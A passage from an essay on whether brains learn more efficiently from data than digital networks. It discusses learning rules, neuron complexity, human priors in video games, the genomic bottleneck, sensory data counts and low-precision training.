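Hinton also thinks that brains have many connections and little experience, while current digital models have the reverse. In an interview that AIhub published, he counted each fixation, a pause of the eyes on one spot, as a training example. A person makes perhaps 10 billion fixations in a lifetime and has about 100 trillion synapses, or about 10,000 synapses per fixation. The language model Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and was trained on about 15 tokens for each one. A fixation takes in far more than a token does, but the brain still clearly has more connections relative to its experience.

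This doesn't show that the brain's ratio depends on its tissue. Hinton said in the same interview that he had tried training an ordinary network with that ratio on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. At 10,000 parameters per image, that comes to 600 million parameters. So a chip can match the brain's ratio on a small problem, although this doesn't show that a brain-sized version could be built.

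Hinton ended up favouring silicon, which complicates citing him as a sceptic about it. He wrote in 2023 that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation", partly because digital machines can use backpropagation, which he thought scaled much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. At a panel that October, recorded by CBMM (2023), a research centre on brains and machines, he said he had believed for fifty years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, and that he no longer really did. If he is right, engineers may have little reason to put the brain's algorithm on a chip. But he was comparing total knowledge, and digital models have had far more data, so his comparison doesn't settle which learner gets more from each example.

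### Learning rules that neurons could use

Backpropagation is the usual way of working out how gradient descent should change each weight in a network with several layers. It suits digital chips but is awkward for neurons. Take a chain in which an input x produces h = w₁x, and h produces the output y = w₂h. If the target is t, the error is e = t − y, and the updates are

w₂ ← w₂ + ηeh

w₁ ← w₁ + ηew₂x

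The update to w₂ can use signals available at that connection, but the update to w₁ includes w₂, the strength of a connection further along. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, so it isn't obvious how this information would get back to w₁. A brain using the textbook method would need a second set of connections with matching strengths. It would also have to keep a record of earlier activity until the error arrived and stop the returning errors from interfering with ordinary signals.

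Researchers have therefore looked for rules that neurons could follow more easily, and they test these rules on digital computers. One rule, feedback alignment, replaces w₂ in the second update with a fixed random number. During training, the forward connections tend to adjust until the random feedback is useful. In target propagation, another family of rules, each layer receives a target for its own activity instead of an error from the layer above.

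In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Hinton, tested rules from both families on image recognition. The rules did well on handwritten digits but far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs in a thousand categories. That was evidence against those rules at that scale, but not against the brain's own rule, which was unknown. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues let networks learn suitable feedback connections using local signals, and came close to backpropagation on ImageNet. The problem of matching strengths, at least, probably doesn't prevent neurons from doing something like backpropagation.

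The forward-forward algorithm, which Hinton proposed in 2022, has no backward pass. The network processes real examples and fake ones, and each layer adjusts its weights to be more active for the real examples and less active for the fakes. In Hinton's small tests, it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and didn't generalise quite as well on several problems. He thought it unlikely to replace backpropagation where power isn't a concern, but saw possible uses in low-power analog hardware and as a model of the cortex.

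None of these results shows that the brain-like rule needs less data. Yuhang Song and colleagues claimed such an advantage in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024 for a principle they call prospective configuration. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the network's activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the activity first settles into a pattern that better fits the correct answer, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely next time.

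Their example is a bear at a river. When it sees the water, it expects to hear the river and smell salmon. One day an ear injury stops it from hearing the water, but it can still smell the salmon. Next time, the bear should expect less sound but no less smell.

A small network can show the difference. The sight input is 1 and feeds a hidden unit h through weight w. The hidden unit predicts sound through weight u and smell through weight v. All three weights start at 1, so both predictions are 1. Today's correct values are 0 for sound and 1 for smell, and the step size is 0.1.

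With backpropagation, the only error is in the sound prediction. The algorithm lowers both u and w to 0.9 because both contributed to that error. The smell prediction also relies on w, so it falls to 0.9 even though it was right.

For prospective configuration, one can use a predictive coding network, which settles on the value of h that makes the total squared mismatch as small as possible:

(h − w)² + (0 − uh)² + (1 − vh)²

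With all the weights at 1, the minimum is at h = 2/3. Each weight then changes to reduce its own mismatch. The weight w falls to about 0.967 and u to 0.956, while v rises to 1.022, which partly offsets the fall in w.

| After one update | Sound (target 0) | Smell (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Prospective configuration | 0.92 | 0.99 |

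Backpropagation reduces the sound error more in this one step, but it increases the smell error by 0.53 for each unit of improvement in sound, compared with 0.16 for prospective configuration. Lower interference of this kind could reduce the data a learner needs, because it would need fewer later examples to relearn what it already knew.

Song and colleagues reported that their networks learned more efficiently than networks trained with backpropagation in several situations that animals face, including online learning (updating after every example), learning from few examples, and learning tasks in succession. They also reported that the principle reproduced patterns from experiments on people and rats. If the gains hold up in larger systems, they would support the idea that engineers are missing a more data-efficient rule. The networks ran on digital hardware, so the gains aren't evidence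 that the rule needs tissue. Tissue might still offer speed, because a physical network could settle by itself, while a chip has to calculate the settling over many small steps.

Scale remains a problem for predictive coding networks, which used to become hard to train as researchers added layers. In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues changed the way weights are initialized and signals are scaled in these networks, and trained versions with up to 128 layers that performed competitively on simple classification tasks. This is progress on depth, but success on simple tasks is weak evidence about how well the networks would learn language. Matching backpropagation's accuracy also wouldn't by itself show that a rule needs less data.

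### What one neuron does

A unit in an ordinary artificial network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function such as a threshold. Biological neurons do more than this, as Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*. Dendrites can produce local spikes before any signal reaches the cell body. A single input may trigger such a spike, while two together can prevent the spike by pushing the voltage too high. A dendrite can therefore compute "one or the other, but not both" (exclusive or).

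A single threshold unit can't compute XOR. Suppose it is active when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ. It must be silent with no input, so θ is at least 0. Each input alone must activate it, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than θ. But then their sum is also greater than θ, so the unit is active when both inputs arrive, when it should be silent. An artificial network needs extra units to compute XOR.

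In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues measured the complexity of a whole neuron by training artificial networks to predict how a detailed computer simulation of a rat cortical neuron would respond to many patterns of input. Patel and colleagues, who describe the cell as human rather than rat, report that a network needed five to eight layers to imitate it accurately. When Beniaguev's group removed the effects of NMDA receptors, which respond strongly only when a chemical signal arrives while the membrane voltage is already raised, one layer was enough.

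This suggests that treating one neuron as one artificial unit greatly underestimates the brain's computing power. Dettmers (2015) had similarly argued that discoveries about active processing in neurons' connections raised estimates of that power by many orders of magnitude. But both arguments are about the amount of computation. Beniaguev's group didn't let the simulated neuron's synapses learn during the test, so the result doesn't show how many examples a neuron needs to learn. The neuron was also a simulation, so a digital computer had calculated every response that the artificial network was trained to imitate.

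Byrnes replies that the brain's algorithm may not use much of this detail. The number of layers measures how hard it is to predict everything the neuron does, including any effects the algorithm doesn't use. His comparison with simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator applies here too. Exclusive or can be written in one line of code, so a programmer who knows that neurons use it doesn't have to simulate a dendrite.

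Such details could still affect sample efficiency. A learner may need fewer examples of an exclusive-or (XOR) pattern if its individual units can already compute XOR than if it has to combine several simple units to do so. The NMDA receptor would be particularly risky to leave out, because neuroscientists have long linked it to changes in synaptic strength as well as to the responses that Beniaguev's group studied.

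### Do these arguments deny the strict claim?

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a paper that sorts objections to digital consciousness, shows how one biological fact can support very different conclusions. Some critics think that scientists pay too much attention to spikes and too little to everything else neurons do. If so, the relevant computation might be too complex for a digital system to do in a reasonable time, or the process might have to be analog. A digital mind might also still be possible, with limits only on which algorithms could produce it. The same distinctions are useful for asking whether the physical medium changes learning.

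Only the inseparability argument might contradict the strict claim's assumption that a chip can run the brain's algorithm. Milinkovic suggests that biological computation may differ in structure from computation in Turing's sense. If some step in learning were impossible to compute, no digital machine could run the identical algorithm, and the strict claim would never apply. But he is still working on a formal definition of biological computation, and he hasn't identified a step in learning that a program can't approximate as closely as the brain's own noise allows. Cao's argument is mainly about what is physically feasible. An accurate enough copy may be impractical to run. That would matter a great deal to engineers, but the strict claim would still be true.

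Hinton's argument implies that chips and brains are unlikely to run the same algorithm, because engineers have a method that suits chips better. Beniaguev's result implies that copying the brain takes more computation if the details of its neurons matter. Neither is a reason to expect two machines running the same algorithm to have different learning curves. Evidence of such a difference would have to come from matched learners on the same task. Even the cultured neurons that have learned to play the video game Pong differ from the software they have been compared with in much more than their medium.

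The loose claim is more vulnerable, since each of these arguments identifies something an engineer might leave out of a copy that is only similar. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) warn in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that betting heavily on the algorithm alone could miss crucial details of the brain. They were concerned with copying its robustness, but the warning also applies to its data needs. The one-weight machine shows that such an omission can prevent learning no matter how much data is available. With a step size of 1.9, the machine with g = 0.8 gets its error below 1 percent in eight examples. If an engineer who doesn't know that g exists copies the rule to a machine with g = 1.2, the error grows by 28 percent with every example.

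## The case that the gap comes from unequal comparisons

Knoche thinks present networks look wasteful mainly because they start with less than people do and learn from a different kind of data. Engineers often "fine-tune" a network, which means training it a little more for a particular job after it has already trained on a huge body of data. In Knoche's view, a learner driver's thirty hours are fine-tuning after nearly two decades of general training. A network that starts with random weights has only the driving data, so it must also learn from that data what a road is and that a parked car still exists when a lorry passes in front of it.

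Jacob Cannell, who had argued in 2015 that the brain is a general-purpose learning machine, reached a similar view in 2022 after comparing animal brains with artificial networks. He thinks the human brain is a standard primate brain that is larger and trains for longer. Through language, people also learn from what earlier generations found out, a much richer source than one animal's experience.

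Starting knowledge can replace data. Suppose a learner has to find the one correct hypothesis among 1,024 equally likely ones, and each example rules out half of those that remain. It needs ten examples. A learner with the same learning rule and the same kind of examples needs only five if it starts by assuming the answer is among a particular 32. But if the answer isn't among those 32, the second learner will never find it.

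Trained networks show the same effect. Knoche points out that a leading language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. The model sees that example after training on trillions of tokens, just as the teenager's first driving lesson comes after sixteen years of life. So the driving comparison is unfair if it counts the machine's data from the start of training but the teenager's only from the first lesson. The word comparison doesn't have this problem, because the child's 100 million words are counted from birth. To explain that gap, Knoche needs something the word count leaves out, such as what evolution supplied or what the child saw and touched.

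### Games without the familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge when they play a new game. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that looked different but kept the same rules, layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

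| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| As above, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
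| All of these cues hidden together | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

Knowing that keys open doors helped, but more general assumptions helped more. The single changes that hurt players most were those that kept them from telling which things were objects worth investigating, or from assuming that things that look alike behave alike. In the original game nearly everyone got the key before going to the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. Rotating the screen so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about 3 minutes.

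When all the visual cues were hidden, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Those who quit were probably doing worse than those who finished, so the 20-minute average may understate how hard this version was.

The altered games might simply have been harder to see. To check this, the researchers tested a program that learns by trial and error and gets a bonus for reaching situations it can't yet predict. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the program. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the program. Hiding visual similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. This is probably because the program uses a convolutional network, which looks for the same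 patterns all over an image and so has an assumption about similarity built in.

These results show that people bring a lot of useful knowledge to a game, but not that people without this knowledge would learn like the program. In an earlier test on a small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When the pictures were changed, people needed 6,500, so the ratio fell to about 600. If hiding every cue had slowed people elevenfold, as it did in the large game, they would have needed about 33,000 key presses, and the program would still have needed about 120 times as many.

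Prior knowledge could also explain some of that remaining factor. Even in the hardest version, players knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves them left and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also built a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they could barely finish themselves even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. But nobody can remove everything an adult knows, so this method can't measure how efficient the human learning algorithm is by itself.

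Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much.

### Giving the assumptions to a machine

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried the reverse experiment. They built a program called EMPA with assumptions similar to the ones people seem to have. It assumes that the world contains objects of different kinds, that objects of one kind behave alike, that some chase or avoid others, and that things happen when objects touch.

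EMPA searches for a set of rules that explains its observations. A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 125, so about 125 perfectly informative yes-or-no observations could identify the right set. By comparison, a network with a million 16-bit weights has 16 million bits to set, although many settings would produce the same behaviour.

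The program also chooses its own experiments. If it has no data on what happens when the player touches a blue block, it plans to touch one. Once it has a likely set of rules, it simulates possible moves and picks a promising sequence. Pushing a box into a hole may bring no points, but the planner can count it as progress towards the exit.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with about twenty people playing each. EMPA and the people both saw objects as plain coloured blocks, and the people still usually learned a game within a few hundred actions, so they didn't need pictures of keys and monsters to learn fast. This fits the other study's finding that assumptions about objects in general matter more. EMPA's learning efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a standard deep-learning program for video games,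 was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

These ratios reflect how many levels each player won as well as how much data it used, because the score multiplies the share of levels won by the number of levels won per step. If one player wins all five levels in 1,000 steps and another wins only one in the same number of steps, the first scores 25 times as high. The gap in raw step counts is also large, though. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while Double DQN took 250,000 steps to win two and hadn't won a third after a million.

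A commenter under Knoche's post cited EMPA in support of Knoche's argument. Another replied that a system that isn't a deep network provides no evidence about deep networks. The first commenter called this a fair point but had read part of Knoche's argument as covering more than deep learning. In a separate reply, a commenter disputed the objection and argued that EMPA shows where human efficiency comes from, since known methods can match people once someone supplies the right assumptions.

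EMPA shows that the right assumptions greatly reduce the data a system needs, so the objection about deep networks is too strong. But it doesn't show that those assumptions would have the same effect in an ordinary network, because EMPA differs from Double DQN in its learning algorithm as well as its starting knowledge. EMPA also needed its planned experiments. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced them with mostly random exploration, it failed on many games even though it kept its assumptions about objects.

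Another problem is that EMPA's assumptions closely fitted the test. EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to see. It describes its theories in part of the language the games were written in. EMPA is like the learner who knows that the answer is among 32 hypotheses, and its designers made sure that its hypotheses included the answer. The researchers say it's an open question whether the approach would work as well in worlds that fit the program's assumptions less closely. They also think that other methods, including deep learning, might acquire similar assumptions without anyone writing them in.

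### What a genome can carry

People start a task with knowledge from both earlier experience and evolution. Dubey's group note that babies have a primitive idea of objects by about two months, start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. This order roughly matches how much each kind of knowledge helped in their game. The order doesn't show how much of the earliest knowledge is innate, because a two-month-old has already had two months of data.

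The size of the genome limits what evolution can pass on through DNA. Each position holds one of four bases, which takes 2 bits to record. The human genome has about 3 billion positions, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, so storing one bit for each would take about 25,000 genomes. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that an explicit wiring list for the cortex alone would take at least 10¹⁵ bits.

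The genome of the small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has plenty of room for a complete list of the connections between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so there are 302 × 302, or about 91,000, possible connections, and its genome can hold about 200 million bits.

Zador (2019) introduced the term "genomic bottleneck" for the compression of innate abilities into a genome in *A critique of pure learning*. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate and that highly structured wiring at birth lets animals learn the rest quickly. Foals walk within hours of birth. Different species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and a mouse raised by another species still digs like its biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea.

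People depend on learning perhaps more than any other animal, as Zador acknowledges, so we can't infer much about how a child learns algebra from a foal's first steps. His more useful examples combine innate ability with learning. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest. They are born with the tendency to make such maps but learn each one from experience.

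If the genome can't hold a finished set of weights for the human brain, it could still specify several things that would reduce the data a child needs:

- Wiring rules can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.
- Learning settings take few bits too. In the example with one weight, changing the step size from 1.9 to 0.5 cuts the number of examples needed from 44 to 7. Timing may also matter. Byrnes cites simulations of the visual cortex by O'Reilly that learned nothing useful unless the part that tracks where things are trained before the part that identifies them.
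- Built-in rewards could direct a child's attention to faces and voices. The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Those regions overlap with Byrnes's "steering subsystem". This fits the idea that evolution put much of its detail into rewards and instincts, although many cell types there may do other jobs.
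- A short rule can generate practice data. Before an animal opens its eyes, waves of activity sweep across the retina. In an online exchange with Byrnes, a researcher who studies this activity suggested that evolution had tailored it as training data. Byrnes thought it carried too little information to explain much, and might speed up development by a few days.

There is some evidence from language models that short rules can provide useful practice. Knoche cites a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a model on patterns from simple artificial rules before training it on real text. It then learned from the real text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model without this practice. The saving is real but tiny next to a gap of 150,000 times or more.

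### Testing the genomic bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. A small "genomic" network produced the starting weights of a larger one, which then learned to classify images. The researchers alternated between training the large network on its task and training the small one to reproduce the resulting weights.

For handwritten digits, the large network had about 600,000 parameters and the small one about 2,000. With no further training, the large network classified 94 percent of new digits correctly, compared with 10 percent for random weights and about 98 percent after full training. So a short description can encode a lot of ability. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photos in ten categories, the network reached 76 percent after 92-fold compression with no further training, and 89 percent after full training.

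The compressed start put the network further along on CIFAR-10 but didn't make it learn faster. When the researchers shifted its learning curve sideways, it lined up with the curve of a network that had started from random weights. In the one-weight example, this is like starting with an error of 0.125 instead of 1. The learner needs four examples instead of seven to get below 0.01, but each example still halves the error. That counts as better sample efficiency by the usual definition, although the learning rule is no better.

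The benefit also depended on the new task. Starting weights designed for digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. When the task changed from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers, starting weights for the first two layers helped learning, while those for the last two hindered it. The early layers presumably detect features that many images share. Innate help with such general features would be more useful to a child than finished answers to particular problems.

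In a control test on digits, the researchers shuffled the generated weights among the connections. The network's accuracy before training fell to chance, but the network still learned markedly faster than usual. A suitable overall spread of weights therefore saved data even without specific wiring, and such a spread takes very few bits to describe.

These experiments support the possibility that a starting state can be both compact and valuable, but they don't show how much of a person's advantage comes from one. The small network also got its information from training on the same sort of images, so that data was still needed. A starting state can be very hard to find even when its description is short. Evolution got its data from a vast number of lives, and Knoche points out that engineers would need a substitute, such as designing the rewards themselves or running an automated search.

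### Counting what a child sees

Counting only words also leaves out almost everything a child's senses take in. In 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a child receives about 1.15 petabytes (1.15 million gigabytes) through the optic nerves in the first four years, assuming 2 million fibres in the two nerves, 10 bytes per fibre per second, and 16,000 waking hours. A text corpus of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 20 terabytes, so by this estimate the four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data.

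The figure for each fibre is probably too high. Koch and colleagues measured signals in guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second through about a million fibres. That is 10 *bits* per fibre per second, where LeCun had assumed 10 bytes, or 80 bits. The two eyes also see much the same scene, so Knoche counts the second eye as adding only 20 percent. For a twelve-year-old with about 200 million waking seconds, the two estimates are:

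| | LeCun's assumptions | Corrected assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per second from both eyes | 160 million | 12 million |
| Visual bits by age twelve | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Tokens in the text corpus | 10 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Bits per token | 16 | 4 |
| Bits in the text corpus | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Visual data divided by text | 200 | 15 |

The text totals match by coincidence. The second corpus has four times as many tokens, but each is counted as a quarter as many bits. The figure of 4 bits per token estimates information content, assuming about four characters per token and one bit per character. This is less than the space a token takes on a disk, because much of a text is predictable from what came before.

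The corrected ratio still overcounts visual data relative to text. The text figure excludes nearly all predictable material, but the visual figure excludes only what the retina itself compresses. Much of what remains may be predictable, as when a child sees the same kitchen every morning for years. If 90 percent of the retina's output is predictable from earlier experience, the ratio falls from 15 to 1.5, and if 99 percent is predictable, it falls to 0.15. Knoche accepts that there is further redundancy and concludes only that the two totals are probably within about a factor of ten of each other. Byrnes adds that many leading models also train on images, which should be included in the machine's total.

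Even so, this is a big change from the comparison of words, where the machine had up to 400,000 times as many. A child hears "zebra" after years of seeing animals, legs and stripes, so the word only has to attach to something the child can already pick out. A model trained only on text has to work out what a zebra is from other words. But counting bits doesn't measure how much a bit of vision is worth compared with a bit of text, since a million bits from looking at the kitchen floor won't teach anyone algebra.

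### People who can't see or hear

The strongest reply to this count is Byrnes's point that people who are blind from birth or deafblind have normal abilities. If large amounts of visual data explained why people learn so much from so few words, removing that data should seriously impair their learning.

How much data these people lose depends on how one counts the other senses. Byrnes wrote from memory that vision supplies more than 99 percent of sensory data, and he put vision and hearing together at more than 99.5 percent. On those figures, a blind twelve-year-old has received at most about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, a seventh of the text corpus, and a deafblind one at most about a thirteenth. But Knoche guesses that the other senses might double the visual total, in which case a blind child would still have received about 15 times as much as the text corpus. The two guesses differ by a factor of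 about a hundred, and Byrnes says even the method of counting is controversial.

Even if Byrnes's percentages are right, a deafblind child has received far more than 100 million words' worth of data, so counting all the senses still shrinks the gap from a factor of hundreds of thousands to about thirteen. But if people can lose 99 percent of their sensory data and still reach normal intelligence, most of those bits can't have contributed much. That makes it hard to justify counting each one as equal to a bit of text.

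Someone who thinks sensory data is important can answer that the senses provide overlapping information. People can learn by sight or by touch that a table has edges and stays where it is. Hands supply far fewer bits than eyes, but they may supply most of the useful facts about objects. Blind people also choose what to touch and ask about, and they learn from what sighted people tell them. I find this answer plausible, but if it's right, the number of visual bits isn't what makes people learn well.

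Another answer is that blind people have the same evolved starting state as everyone else. That may be true, but it moves the explanation from data to evolution. It also fits Byrnes's view, since a better learning algorithm would be part of what everyone inherits.

This evidence is limited because Byrnes was talking about how capable people become, while sample efficiency also depends on how much experience they need to get there. A fair test would compare the ages at which blind and sighted children acquire abilities that don't depend directly on sight. Helen Keller, the best-known case, is also imperfect evidence because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

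### Cannell's capacity rule

Cannell offers a more general reason to think that brains and networks are less different than they look. He proposes that a learner's ability depends mostly on the total computation it does while learning, provided that its capacity is roughly proportional to its data. Capacity here means the number of bits its connections can store. He argues that a general learner shouldn't have much less capacity than data, because in the worst case it may have to store everything it receives. The last column here divides his estimates of data by his estimates of capacity:

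| Learner | Capacity in bits | Data in bits | Data ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10⁵ | 10⁸ | 1,000 |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 100 |
| Cat | 10¹³ | 10¹³ | 1 |
| Raven | 2 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 5 |
| Human | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 10 |
| AlphaGo | 2 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1,000 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹² | 2 |
| Chinchilla | 2 × 10¹² | 10¹³ | 5 |

AlphaGo was the first program to play the board game Go at a professional level. GPT-3 and Chinchilla are language models from 2020 and 2022. Cannell assumes that the human brain has 200 trillion synapses at 5 bits each and has received about 30 years of visual input at 10 million bits per second.

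The rule fits one later model, Kimi K2, better than another, Llama 4 Scout. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which can store 16 trillion bits at 16 bits each. At Cannell's rate of about 10 bits per token, its 15.5 trillion training tokens contain 155 trillion bits. The ratio of data to storage is about 10, the same as for a person. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters and trained on 40 trillion tokens, which gives a ratio of about 230.

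The rule does moderately well. Capacity in the table varies by a factor of 10 billion, while the ratio stays between 1 and 1,000. But a thousandfold range is too wide to settle whether people need a tenth or a hundredth as much data as machines. Several entries are also rough guesses. For example, Cannell assumed that a cat's eyes supply a tenth as many bits as a person's.

The result for language depends almost entirely on what counts as data. Cannell gives the language areas of the brain a capacity of 10¹⁴ bits. If only words count, he estimates that these areas receive about 6 × 10¹⁰ bits by the age of thirty, which is far below their capacity and breaks the rule. If everything they receive from the rest of the brain counts, his estimate is about 10¹⁵ bits, which satisfies the rule.

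This also explains an apparent conflict with Hinton's view that brains have little experience for their size. Hinton counts 10 billion eye fixations, while Cannell counts 10¹⁶ bits. That is a million bits per fixation, compared with about 10 bits per token, so a person can have few examples and still receive a great deal of data.

Knoche uses both ways of counting. In discussing the senses, he finds that a child takes in at least about as much data as a language model. In discussing the brain's size, he treats it as a huge network that learns from little data. Each count may suit a particular comparison, since a child does encounter few words and a learner driver does have few hours on the road. But one can't explain the same gap by claiming both that the child actually has plenty of data and that a big brain makes up for having little.

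Even a precise version of Cannell's rule wouldn't show that brains and networks are equally sample-efficient, because it describes how much data successful learners receive, not how little they need. Two learners could have the same capacity and receive the same amount of data, even if one of them could have succeeded with much less.

The same problem affects Cannell's claim that brains and networks converge. He cites brain-imaging studies in which language models and the brain's language areas represented words in similar ways, and argues that similar training data leads to similar circuits. That is some evidence that both find similar solutions. But if a language model needed 100,000 times as many words to find its solution, the similarity doesn't explain why it needed so many more.

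### Equal experience

Byrnes already accounts for the teenager's earlier experience in his challenge to current algorithms. If he is right that no current algorithm could learn to drive in thirty hours after eighteen years of videos, books and virtual worlds, part of the gap remains even when the comparison is fair.

Knoche accepts some of this. He thinks researchers still lack a few ideas about how to train a model of the world that a learner can reuse and keep updating, but he doubts they will look very different from today's methods. He gives about a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an existing program that learns to play video games, could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer.

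Two years of driving is much less than the companies have used, but hundreds of times more than thirty hours. Knoche's proposed learner would get more driving instead of the general education, so even if it succeeded, it wouldn't quite meet Byrnes's challenge. Its success would show that a much larger network can learn to drive from far less data than today's systems use, but not whether any existing algorithm can use eighteen years of other experience to learn to drive quickly.

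## What happens when the hardware changes and the algorithm does not

A direct test of whether the physical medium affects learning would keep the algorithm and the data fixed and change only the machine. Nobody can do this with a brain, but engineers do something close to it when they move a training run to lower-precision arithmetic or an unusual chip.

### Coarser numbers

Engineers have trained most language models with 16-bit numbers. Recent NVIDIA chips can also multiply 4-bit numbers, at four to six times the speed. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, which stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Small blocks of numbers share a scale factor to cover a wider range. If the largest number in a block is 12, the chip divides the whole block by 2. A value of 4.6 becomes 2.3, rounds to 2 and counts as 4 when scaled back up.

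Rounding each update to the nearest available value can stop learning altogether. Suppose that, after scaling, every example calls for a change of 0.2 to some weight, and the closest available values are 0 and 0.5. The change rounds to 0, so the weight never moves, however much data the network gets. The usual remedy is stochastic rounding, which here gives 0.5 with 40 percent probability and 0 otherwise. This makes each update noisier but keeps the average at 0.2.

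NVIDIA (2025), in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, trained a 12-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format called NVFP4, using stochastic rounding and several other corrections. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared ten 4-bit recipes on one model. The table shows how much higher the loss was in 4-bit training. Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token.

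| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Extra loss in 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit | Under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% near the end |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | About 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | Under 1.2% |
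| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active per token) | 1 trillion | 16-bit | Under 0.81% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | 16-bit | 0.87% to 6.53%, depending on the recipe |

8-bit training costs less than 16-bit training. DeepSeek reported in its 2024 paper on the V3 model that 8-bit training kept the loss within 0.25 percent of a 16-bit run.

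These differences hardly show up in tests of ability. NVIDIA's 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, compared with 62.62 percent for the 8-bit version. The 4-bit model did better on school mathematics problems and about 3 points worse on programming, though NVIDIA suspects the programming gap may be noise. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching a 4-bit run to 8-bit after 19 trillion tokens improved the loss but not the test scores.

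But a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in data. NVIDIA also trained its 8-billion-parameter model in MXFP4, a 4-bit format with larger blocks and cruder scale factors. The loss was about 2.5 percent above the 16-bit run, compared with 1.5 percent for NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 1.36 trillion tokens to match the loss NVFP4 reached with 1 trillion, so closing a gap of one percentage point took 36 percent more data. At that rate, NVFP4 would need over 50 percent more data to match the 16-bit run, although NVIDIA didn't test this.

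Here, a change in arithmetic directly affected sample efficiency. As with the noisy one-weight learner, this doesn't contradict the strict claim, because a 16-bit chip that imitated the same rounding would also need the extra tokens. Researchers often test low-precision training by imitating the rounding in this way. But describing both runs as "gradient descent on the same text" would miss a 36 percent difference.

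The algorithm also changed more than the phrase "4-bit training" suggests. NVIDIA kept 16 percent of the 12-billion-parameter model's linear layers in 16-bit and stored the main copy of the weights in 32-bit. The chip therefore did rough calculations but stored the weights precisely. In a brain, the synapses themselves fluctuate, so these runs don't test the kind of noise that Raman and O'Leary studied.

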